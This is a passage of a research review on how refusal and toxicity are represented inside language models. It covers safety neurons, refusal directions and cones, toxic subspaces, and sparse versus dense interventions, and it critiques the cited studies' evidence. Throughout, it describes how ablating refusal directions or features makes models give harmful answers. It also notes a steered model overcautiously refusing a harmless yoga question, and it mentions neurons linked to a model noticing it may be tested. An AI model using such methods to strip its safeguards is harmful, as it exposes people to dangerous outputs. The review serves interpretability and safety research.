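To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own set with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' sets. They repeated everything with larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). The table gives results for their two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate effects from gradients. "Reuse" is the share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task set.

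| Measure | MLP neurons: EAP-IG / RelP | Attention heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG / RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 3.9% / 4.5% | 88.6% / 78.4% |
| Average necessity | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.11 |
| Average specificity gap | 29.4 / 26.8 points | 0.7 / 5.4 points |

The neuron sets were specific, but most neurons that ranked highly on one example didn't recur often enough to be included. Even 4% recurrence is far more than chance would give, since a neuron with a random 10% chance of appearing in each list would almost never appear in half of 1,000 lists. The larger components recurred on most examples of a task but were less specific, because ablating another task's set did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own.

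Some of that reuse was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains 24. With EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. The whole model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two examples, even from different tasks, had to share most of theirs. Each MLP block contains more than 9,000 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons inside it.

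The ranking method sometimes affected which components were selected more than the task did. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A researcher using only one method could therefore easily mistake an effect of the ranking method for the structure of the model.

These conclusions don't depend on zeroing the neurons. When Li and Subramani instead replaced the neuron sets' activations with averages over altered versions of the prompts, necessity stayed at 0.49 for EAP-IG and fell slightly for RelP, from 0.50 to 0.45. The specificity gaps grew to 36.1 and 30.7 points. They also tried sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons, but only in Gemma 2 2B. The feature sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets and equally specific, but average reuse rose only from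 9% to 17%, mostly because of addition.

The specificity gap also depends on which tasks researchers compare. Neuron sets for most pairs of tasks hardly overlapped, but those for the easier and harder science questions did overlap. A set of safety neurons might look specific when compared with arithmetic but much less so when compared with helpfulness, because Chen and colleagues found many neurons in both the safety and helpfulness sets.

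Units that recur across examples may not be the ones a model needs for a task. In one of the six tasks, Gemma 2 2B had to name the recipient, and ablating the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across examples left its accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's top 10% of features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to another.

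Refusal could work in a similar way. Chat prompts share formatting, and harmful requests share phrases such as "how do I", so units that respond to every harmful request may be responding partly to the formatting and phrasing. Zhao and colleagues required their safety units to pass a threshold on every query, which favours such units. Their ablation results show that the units matter for refusals, but not that they detect what is harmful about each request.

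Chen and colleagues' 20,000 safety neurons could combine many smaller groups that matter for different requests, because their ranking pooled answers to many different prompts. This is plausible because the rows Eswar and colleagues selected for hate in Qwen3-8B had little overlap with those for medical or legal requests. If, for example, a typical refusal needed only 1,000 of the 20,000 neurons, and a different 1,000 for each kind of request, the mechanism would be sparser on any one prompt than the 5% figure suggests. Patching progressively smaller sets, chosen separately for each kind of request, would test this.

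## Are refusal and toxicity better described as directions than as sets of neurons?

Directions are a better guide than sets of neurons to changing refusal and toxicity. Adding one direction increased refusals, and removing it reduced them, in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Removing a few directions also makes several models much less toxic. But a direction describes only the combined signal, which thousands of neurons may have produced. Later studies also found more than one direction that controls refusal, so the "single direction" account needs qualifying.

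### How neurons add up to a direction

The residual stream is a sum, so its dot product with a direction is also a sum. If x is the residual stream at some layer and r is a direction of length 1, then, leaving out constant terms,

x · r = (embedding · r) + (attention outputs · r) + Σ mᵢ(vᵢ · r)

The embedding is the vector the token starts with, and the last sum runs over every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. A neuron contributes a lot when its activation mᵢ is large and its value vector vᵢ has a large component along r.

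Suppose that on a harmful request, one neuron contributes 10 to the refusal direction and 9,000 others contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 100. The strongest neuron contributes 1,000 times as much as any other, but only a tenth of the total. If the model refuses whenever the total is above 50, ablating that neuron lowers the total to 90 and the model still refuses.

Small contributions matter this much only if they mostly have the same sign. With random signs, the 9,000 small contributions would typically add up to about √9,000 × 0.01 = 0.95, and the one strong neuron would supply most of the total. A list of the strongest neurons would look the same whether the signs mostly agree or are random.

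A constant contribution does not help separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the relevant measure is the difference between a neuron's average contribution on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is also a difference of averages, so adding these differences over all components gives exactly the length of the original difference vector. Each component can therefore be assigned a share of the direction. These shares count only what a component writes directly, so they miss any effect an early neuron has by changing the activations of later ones.

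*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares the value vectors of individual neurons with refusal directions in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. It selects neurons linked to the model's remarks that it may be undergoing testing. It counts a neuron as strongly aligned if its absolute cosine similarity with the refusal direction is in the top 0.1% for its layer. Such neurons were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common in the selected sets as in matched random ones, but still made up fewer than 1% of the selected neurons.

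### The single-direction account

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. At many places in each model, they averaged the activations separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages. They then kept the difference vector that worked best on separate validation prompts.

They tested that vector by removing it and by adding it. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, and removing the direction from the residual stream sharply reduced those refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

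Removing the direction also did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The row edits of Eswar and colleagues damaged mathematics far more.

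That makes the direction quite specific, but removing it is not a sparse intervention on neurons. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and removing one of them throughout the model cancels what all 352,256 MLP neurons and every attention head write along it.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but "necessary" is too strong for some of their results. After they removed the direction, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of one set of test requests with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and to 62.9% without that prompt. Qwen-72B showed almost no difference (78.0% with its system prompt and 79.2% without). Further tests suggested that the wording of the system prompt does not fully explain why the two models differ, but something besides this direction evidently helps prevent harmful answers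 in Llama-2.

The meaning of the direction is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. A direction for perceived harm would pass the same two-way test if the model refuses whatever it perceives as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao et al. (2025, not the group that studied safety-specific neurons) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. They also found that a model could still represent a request as harmful when it did not refuse.

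### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They trained each direction to induce and suppress refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the averaged ones. The averaged directions therefore seem to include something besides refusal.

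They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of only 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of the vectors at its edges, so directions can look quite different and still do the same job. The cones became less reliable as they grew. More of the 256 directions sampled from each one had weak effects, especially in smaller models.

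Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, which combine their inputs in non-linear ways. They therefore used a stricter test, in which two directions are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

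Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal much more than random ones did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. This is good evidence that no single direction carries everything relevant to refusal. But all of these directions were trained on examples from a model steered with the averaged direction, so each was trained to reproduce much the same change in behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

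### Steering along a direction and using it

A direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains one way this can happen. Suppose two coordinates describe part of an MLP layer's state. The first varies between prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0 on normal prompts, so it is dormant. The state is (1, 0) on one prompt and (5, 0) on another.

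Patching either coordinate alone from the second prompt into the first does not change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them does. The difference between the states is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the patched state is (3, 2). The output changes because the dormant coordinate is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt.

Optimisation makes this kind of problem more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied why patching a trained direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state does. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the rest has an effect of −2, the whole has an effect of 1, but a method that optimises for large effects will select the part with an effect of 3.

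In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, and a trained direction moved its answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Most such excesses disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect. Their tasks did not include refusal, but the same caution applies to the cones, because Wollschläger and colleagues also trained directions according to their effects. Averaged directions are less prone to this problem, although Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidates by effect.

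Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text in the prompt could affect how strongly one of their independent directions appeared in the model's activations. Specially optimised text did reduce its strength, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction when it handles ordinary requests.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests that lack essential information, and questions that treat the model as a person.

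In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space that large would have a similarity close to 0. The higher values may reflect a component that the categories share, but they could also come from the baseline alone, because most of the directions used the same set of harmless prompts as their baseline. If the averages for two unrelated categories and the baseline are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the baseline to the two categories then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

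The steering results are better evidence that the 11 directions share something. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. In Gemma, adding any of the directions raised refusals to at least 92% for harmful prompts and 93% for harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the responses. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced responses stressing that it is not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short statements of confusion.

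At those strengths the model refuses almost everything, so the directions would look alike even if they differed at lower strengths. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker settings, though some non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception in Qwen-7B, where it left refusals at about 50%.

In Gemma, removing a single category's direction ended between 0% and 14% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing one direction computed from all the categories together ended 81%. So although adding almost any of the directions caused refusals, removing a single category's direction usually didn't stop them. A model would behave this way if several contributions added up and it refused once their total passed a threshold, as in the example with ten neurons. The exact figures need some caution, because removing a safety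 direction ended most safety refusals in another test. That is hard to reconcile with the mixed set, where removing the main safety direction ended only 2% to 14% of refusals in the three models.

Joad and colleagues also examined the directions with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across the categories, while a larger set was tied to particular topics or styles. Directions rebuilt from each category's refusal features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. These results support an account in which categories share some of the mechanism and add parts of their own.

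Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared baseline in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, so the model can't know the answer, another asks for something real but sensitive, and each has its own answerable control. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The triangle effect can't explain this because each direction had a separate baseline, so the similarity is stronger evidence of a common component than the values of 0.4 to 0.6.

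Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction, the one midway between them. This is the same result in another form, because two directions with a cosine similarity of c always have a common part of length √((1 + c)/2). The 0.92 is less impressive given that the formula yields 0.71 even for perpendicular directions, which share nothing.

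A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because a classifier can recognise many of the knowledge prompts by their fictional names, which don't help it recognise safety refusals. Son and colleagues propose that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse and later layers determine why. The peak similarity came a quarter to halfway through the network, which fits that order, but a classifier can't show that those layers determine the refusal.

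Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, suggest that different directions can act alike because they work through mostly the same connections in the model. They obtained refusal vectors in three ways, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, and traced how each vector affected later components. About 10% of the connections between those components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect, and the connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. A set found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

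So quite different vectors can feed into the same later components, at least when researchers add them at the same layer. But these connections are between whole MLP blocks and attention heads, so two vectors could use the same block through different neurons, as Li and Subramani found with different tasks.

### The components that write the refusal direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied the attention layers and MLP blocks that come before the refusal direction takes shape. They asked how many of these components have to stop writing along the direction to reproduce the effect of removing it from the residual stream. A search that dropped one component at a time left 28% to 48% of them, depending on the model. They then tested the components outside this selected set on their own.

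| Model | Selected components | Share of earlier components | Effect compared with removing the direction | Result for the remaining components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

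Siu and colleagues chose the components on one set of prompts and measured the effects on another, so the effects don't depend only on the prompts used for selection. A core of 8 to 12 components stayed the same when they changed how the search broke ties. They conclude that a structured, identifiable mechanism assembles the direction, rather than one spread diffusely through the model.

The sets are small only when counted in whole components. The eight MLP blocks selected in Gemma 2 2B contain more than 73,000 neurons, 31% of the model's MLP neurons. The result is therefore compatible with a mechanism that uses a few neurons in each block or nearly all of them.

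The selected components also wrote only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, measured by their share of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The remaining components wrote the other 37% to 50% but had little effect alone in two of the models. A threshold could explain this. For example, if the model refuses when contributions total more than 50, the selected components might contribute 55 and the others 45. Removing the selected components would then leave 45 and stop refusals, while removing the others would leave 55 and refusals would continue. The small effect of the remaining components therefore doesn't show that they write little of the signal.

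Attention layers made the largest individual contributions in all four models. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two of the selected blocks in Qwen3-4B produced outputs that opposed the refusal direction. These results fit the proposal in *From Detection to Refusal* that attention detects harm and MLP neurons process the signal.

Siu and colleagues report a second kind of sparsity, in the coordinates of the residual stream. They kept the largest coordinates of the refusal direction until these made up 95% of its squared length. That took 51% to 54% of the coordinates, which still had 86% to 99% of the full effect. But a random direction whose coordinates follow a bell curve would need 55% of them to reach the same threshold, so this result is very weak evidence that refusal is concentrated in particular coordinates.

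As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly rotated refusal direction, and it had almost no effect. This doesn't answer the objection, because the rotated vector no longer points along the refusal direction. Cheng and colleagues have a stronger result. They set 85% to 96% of a steering vector's coordinates to zero and kept most of its effect, and their different vectors agreed on some of the coordinates that mattered. But a coordinate of the residual stream is not a neuron, and thousands of neurons can write to each coordinate.

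### Toxic subspaces

For toxicity, researchers have mostly moved from one direction to a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, compared activations for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. In each of the later layers, they found the few perpendicular directions that captured most of the differences between paired texts, then removed these directions from every value vector in the layer.

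Two directions per layer were enough for GPT-2 medium, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. In one layer that was examined, the first two directions promoted swear words and insults, while the next two promoted words about topics such as politics. The experiments on four larger models used ten directions per layer.

The subspace edit lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, a 44% reduction. DPO lowered it to 36.4, a 24% reduction, but that run used only 2,000 pairs of texts. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, which used the same classifier, DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity by 61%. The subspace edit is effective and needs little data, but it doesn't reduce toxicity as much as DPO can.

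It also has to leave out a direction linked to common words. Before choosing the toxic directions, Uppaal and colleagues removed the average activation over the non-toxic texts. Without this step, toxicity fell much further, to 9.9, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. With it, perplexity was 32.5.

Uppaal and colleagues found that the first weight changes DPO would make overlap with the toxic subspace much more than random changes do, especially in later layers. They interpret their edit as a less noisy version of a single DPO step. But both methods use the kind of text pairs that Lee and colleagues made with a toxicity probe, which could explain some of the overlap.

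*Projecting Out the Malice* argues that separate subspaces for each layer are unreliable, because directions from the earliest and latest layers often don't promote toxic words at all. It combines the most toxic directions from all layers into one subspace and removes that subspace from the MLP layers. These are the toxicity scores on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text:

| Model | Original | Separate subspaces | One shared subspace | Random subspace |
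|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 |

The random subspaces had almost no effect on toxicity despite having the same number of dimensions, so the choice of directions matters. The advantage of a shared subspace is less certain, since it was small in two of the four models. The method ranks directions by how many words from a list of swear words they promote. A toxicity classifier is likely to respond to many of the same words, so the scores may measure swearing better than politely worded abuse.

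In the same paper, completely suppressing the 500 value vectors closest to a toxicity probe lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, which agrees with the small share Yang and colleagues found for toxic neurons. Removing a subspace had a larger effect, but it changes every value vector in the edited layers rather than just 500. The result therefore shows that toxic text depends on the directions in that subspace, but doesn't show how many of the neurons that write along them are needed.

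### What each account predicts

The direction and neuron accounts conflict only when they are stated strongly, because a behaviour can depend on one direction that 100,000 neurons write to, or on five directions that 100 neurons write to.

On a strong direction account, neurons matter only through the total they add along the direction, so one set can replace another that adds the same amount. On a strong neuron account, it matters which neurons are active, because they also do things that the direction doesn't capture. The following tests would give different results:

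| Test | Prediction if only the direction matters | Prediction if the particular neurons matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the safety neurons, then add back what was lost along the refusal direction | Refusals return | Refusals remain rare |
| Ablate other neurons that contribute the same total along the direction | Refusals fall by about as much | Refusals fall much less |
| Patch the safety neurons, but leave out the part of the change along the direction | The patch stops working | The patch still mostly works |

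Some existing results favour the direction account. Eswar and colleagues produced refusals with two sets of rows that overlapped little, and Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity as much as DPO with tiny changes to about half of all neurons. Neither experiment matched the totals along a direction, so they are only loose versions of the second test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* includes an intervention much like the third test. The intervention changes the selected neurons but removes the part of the resulting change along the refusal directions.

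The neuron account also lets us make predictions about the input that we can't make from a direction. A refusal direction gives each request a score but doesn't explain why a question about picking a lock scores higher than one about painting a fence. A neuron's key vector determines which inputs activate it, so a correct neuron account should let us predict which new requests will raise the refusal signal and which of those the model will wrongly refuse. The safety-neuron studies have mostly tested whether changing the neurons changes the answers, which is a much easier test to pass.

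## Do sparse interventions achieve more than dense ones of the same size?

In the best-controlled comparison, sparse interventions achieved less. Removing refusal features from Gemma-2-9B produced fewer harmful answers than an equally large shift along one dense direction at the same layer. Sparse interventions did far better in two other models, but in those tests the researchers applied the dense shift at every layer, which can make it look weaker than it is.

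A sparse intervention changes a few chosen units, while a dense one adds a multiple of a direction and changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. If a few units produce refusals, changing only those units should affect refusals more than a dense intervention of the same size. A common measure of size is the length of the change divided by the length of the residual stream vector at the same token.

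Changing a behaviour with a small intervention doesn't by itself prove that the behaviour is localized. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that some features need less steering than others to reach a refusal threshold because many similar features surround them. Steering along one feature also steers along its neighbours, so the effect may not come from that feature alone.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

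The sparse units in these comparisons are features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), not neurons. An SAE approximates the residual stream x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a feature's fixed direction, and each zⱼ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. This resembles the sum over neurons in an MLP block, but a neuron is part of the model, whereas researchers train the SAE afterwards on the model's activations. A feature of the residual stream can also combine the output of thousands of neurons in earlier layers.

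At any single token, removing a set of features subtracts one vector from the residual stream, so a sparse intervention is also a push in some direction. If refusal depended only on the position along one refusal direction, pushing straight along it would be the most efficient intervention. A sparse change of the same size with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that direction would move the model only 60% as far along it. If sparse changes did better, that would suggest the features capture something the direction does not.

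Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that changing about 20 features per prompt could reduce refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were behind refusals for all seven kinds of harm they compared, and changing these had a larger effect than changing the features specific to one kind.

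Suppressing the specific features also lowered the activation of the shared ones, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large lowered it by 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that features for particular harms feed into a smaller group more directly involved in refusal.

The comparison by Yeo and colleagues doesn't show that sparse interventions are more efficient than dense ones. They chose the features using the same prompts they tested on, and they changed features in selected layers but removed the dense direction from all layers. They treat the dense result as an upper limit for the features to approach.

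### Matching size, layer and subspace

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, designed a fairer comparison. They computed a dense direction from the difference between harmful requests that a model refused and ones it answered. They then ranked SAE features by their alignment with this direction and removed varying numbers of the top-ranked features. In the main experiments, they tested each intervention on 960 new requests, 160 in each of six data splits, and counted an answer as harmful only if it was both unsafe and coherent.

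They first compared the two methods in Gemma-2-9B at settings matched by how often the model gave harmful answers (about 10%, 15% or 20% of the time), and found no clear difference. Both methods can reach those rates, but this comparison doesn't show which one needs the smaller disturbance to do so.

The next comparison matched the size of the disturbance, but it was unfair because the dense push was applied at every layer and the sparse method acted at only one. The sparse method seemed better in this comparison, with harmful-answer rates 7 to 10 percentage points higher.

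Suppose, for example, that two interventions each have a total disturbance of 0.40, added up over the layers. One changes layer 20 by 0.40, while the other changes each of 40 layers by 0.01, in the same direction. Suppose also that the components that produce a refusal read the residual stream just after layer 20. By then the first intervention has shifted it by 0.40, but the second has shifted it by only 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, because its other 20 changes are in later layers. If refusals stop once the shift passes 0.30, only the first intervention stops them.

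The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If researchers define the total as the square root of the summed squares, each of the 40 changes can be 0.063, and the shift after layer 20 is about 1.3. Applying both interventions at the same layer removes the bias under either definition.

Luo and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-9B. They also tested a dense push restricted to the subspace of the removed features' directions. The table shows the share of harmful answers after each intervention:

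| Disturbance | Sparse features removed | Dense push, same layer | Dense push, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% (400 features) | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% (800 features) | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% (1,600 features) | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The sparse method's advantage reversed. At the largest disturbance, it was 29 points behind the dense push at the same layer and left the model 12 points worse at school mathematics. Only the 0.7-point gap between the first and last columns at the smallest disturbance was too small to distinguish from zero.

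The subspace restriction is weaker than it sounds. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so 1,600 features can span up to 45% of them. Projecting the dense direction onto a random subspace of that size would keep about 67% of its length. Projecting it onto the features' subspace kept 84%, which is more than chance but still lets the dense push point in nearly its original direction.

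The gap probably widened because the additional features had little to do with refusal, so removing them mostly added disturbance. The 50 highest-ranked features differed between refused and answered requests by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. The average was 0.13 for the top 800 and 0.01 for those ranked 2,401 to 3,200.

This also limits the conclusion, because a better selection method might produce a more efficient set. Yeo and colleagues found that ranking features only by alignment with the refusal direction worked in Llama but did poorly in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked features across all layers instead of one, so the two tests aren't identical. Still, the Gemma-2-9B result is evidence only against the efficiency of these particular features.

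### Coherent answers and a second judge

Removing 3,200 features from Gemma-2-9B left only 31% of its answers coherent. The main judge, a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard, labelled some of the incoherent answers unsafe. Luo and colleagues therefore added an automatic coherence check based on length, variety of words, the share of alphabetic characters and repeated phrases. One person read 101 sampled answers to test these labels. All 30 answers that the judge labelled unsafe but the check flagged as incoherent were indeed incoherent. Of 30 sparse-intervention answers labelled both unsafe and coherent, 25 were actually harmful.

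Yeo and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which Llama Guard counted an answer consisting almost entirely of the word "the" as unsafe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes the opposite mistake, that phrase matching may count repetitive, broken text as a refusal. The same damage can therefore raise or lower the measured refusal rate, depending on the scoring method.

Luo's second judge was a HarmBench classifier that checks whether an answer does what the harmful request asked. Its results confirmed the reversal in Gemma-2-9B. At a disturbance of 0.31, it rated answers harmful in 14.5% of cases with the sparse method and 38.2% with the dense push at the same layer.

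In Gemma-2-2B, switching to the second judge turned the sparse method's lead of roughly 5 points into a deficit of roughly 36. Removing 1,600 features gave a harmful-answer rate of 47.7% according to Llama Guard but 0.8% according to the HarmBench classifier. An all-layer dense push gave 42.3% and 36.3%, respectively. These answers had all passed the coherence check, so fluent text can still mislead a judge.

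The two judges most likely disagreed about the 2B model because the damaged model wrote text that looked unsafe without answering the request. The second judge's instructions did not fit the 2B prompts perfectly, but this is a less likely explanation because the judges nearly agreed on Llama-3.1-8B, which received prompts from the same source.

### Larger and smaller models

The table shows how much of the sparse advantage survives in each model.

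| Model | Result against a dense push at all layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Sparse ahead by 6 to 17 points | Second judge rejects most of the sparse effect; mathematics falls by 44 to 50 points relative to dense |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse ahead by 30 to 38 points | No dense test at the same layer |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sparse ahead by 7 to 10 points | Advantage reverses at the same layer |
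| Gemma-2-27B | Sparse reaches 75%, dense at most 43% | No dense test at the same layer or of similar size |

The Llama result is large, and both judges support it. But the dense intervention was suspiciously weak. It never produced more than 5.7% harmful answers, even at a disturbance of 0.77, although the same direction had identified features that worked. Luo and colleagues attribute the weakness to the geometry of refusal in Llama, but it could also come from applying the direction at every layer. Applying it only at the SAE's layer would help separate the two explanations.

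The 27B comparison doesn't match the sparse and dense interventions for size. The smallest dense disturbance was 0.60, more than twice the 0.28 for the best sparse setting, and it already reduced coherence to 88%. A smaller dense disturbance might have done better. The researchers also ran this model in a compressed form that solved only 12% of the mathematics problems before any intervention, so they could not measure damage to its abilities.

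Yeo and colleagues changed about 20 features per prompt in the same 2B model, and its mathematics accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 60.1%. Much of the damage that Luo and colleagues saw may have come from removing hundreds of features chosen by alignment, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that small models lack usable refusal features.

In Luo's random control on the 27B model, removing 1,600 random features caused a disturbance of only 0.02, presumably because few of them were active. We can therefore conclude little from the control's small effect on harmful answers.

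### Single features and added refusals

No single feature controlled refusal on its own in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the most closely aligned feature produced harmful answers at most 4% of the time, and removing one top feature had an average effect of less than 0.2 percentage points. Each feature could still contribute to refusal, as in the threshold model of ten neurons.

A single feature can still be sufficient to increase refusals. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held one feature in Phi-3 Mini at a high activation. Refusals of unsafe requests on one benchmark rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 6% to 68%. General-knowledge accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, although the model did not refuse any of those questions. Amplifying a feature related to philosophy caused similar damage, so the damage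 seems to come from forcing a feature to stay active rather than from refusal itself.

Luo and colleagues also compared the two methods for adding refusals to Gemma-2-9B. At a disturbance of 0.30, amplifying sparse features reduced harmful answers from 91% to 12%, while a dense push reduced them to 29%. The sparse method had more effect for its size but was much less specific, lowering mathematics accuracy from 70% to 40%, while the dense push lowered it to 68%. They conclude that sparse features are better for removing refusals and dense directions for adding them, but the claim about removing refusals conflicts with their own same-layer result.

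### Evidence that favours sparse features

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found more specific effects in the same 9B model. Removing 250 features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of such requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about its hidden instructions. Removing features associated with those questions reduced refusals of the questions to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Removing random features had no effect.

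This suggests that sparse sets can separate two kinds of refusal. But the test had only about 20 prompts per category, so the 55% could easily be 35% or 75% in a larger sample. The 55% also came from phrase matching, while a language-model judge still classed 70% of the answers to harmful requests as refusals and another 5% as deflections. Khindkar and Povarova didn't test a dense intervention of the same size, so the result is better evidence that sparse interventions are specific than that they achieve more than dense ones of the same size.

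Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten features and added the result to Gemma-2-9B. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 50% to between 71% and 100%, depending on the category, while random features had much weaker effects. If each feature's direction has length 1, their average can't be longer than 1, so the sparse push was at most 60 units long, compared with 100 for the dense pushes they report. This comparison favours sparse features, but many of the dense pushes reached 100% refusal, and shorter ones might have worked just as well.

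The result most favourable to sparse interventions concerns steering topics rather than refusal. The AxBench benchmark had found that simple methods steered models better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected features using labelled posts from online forums and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still worked better. Poor feature selection can therefore make sparse methods look weak, but the study didn't compare interventions of the same size.

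### An equivalent test on neurons

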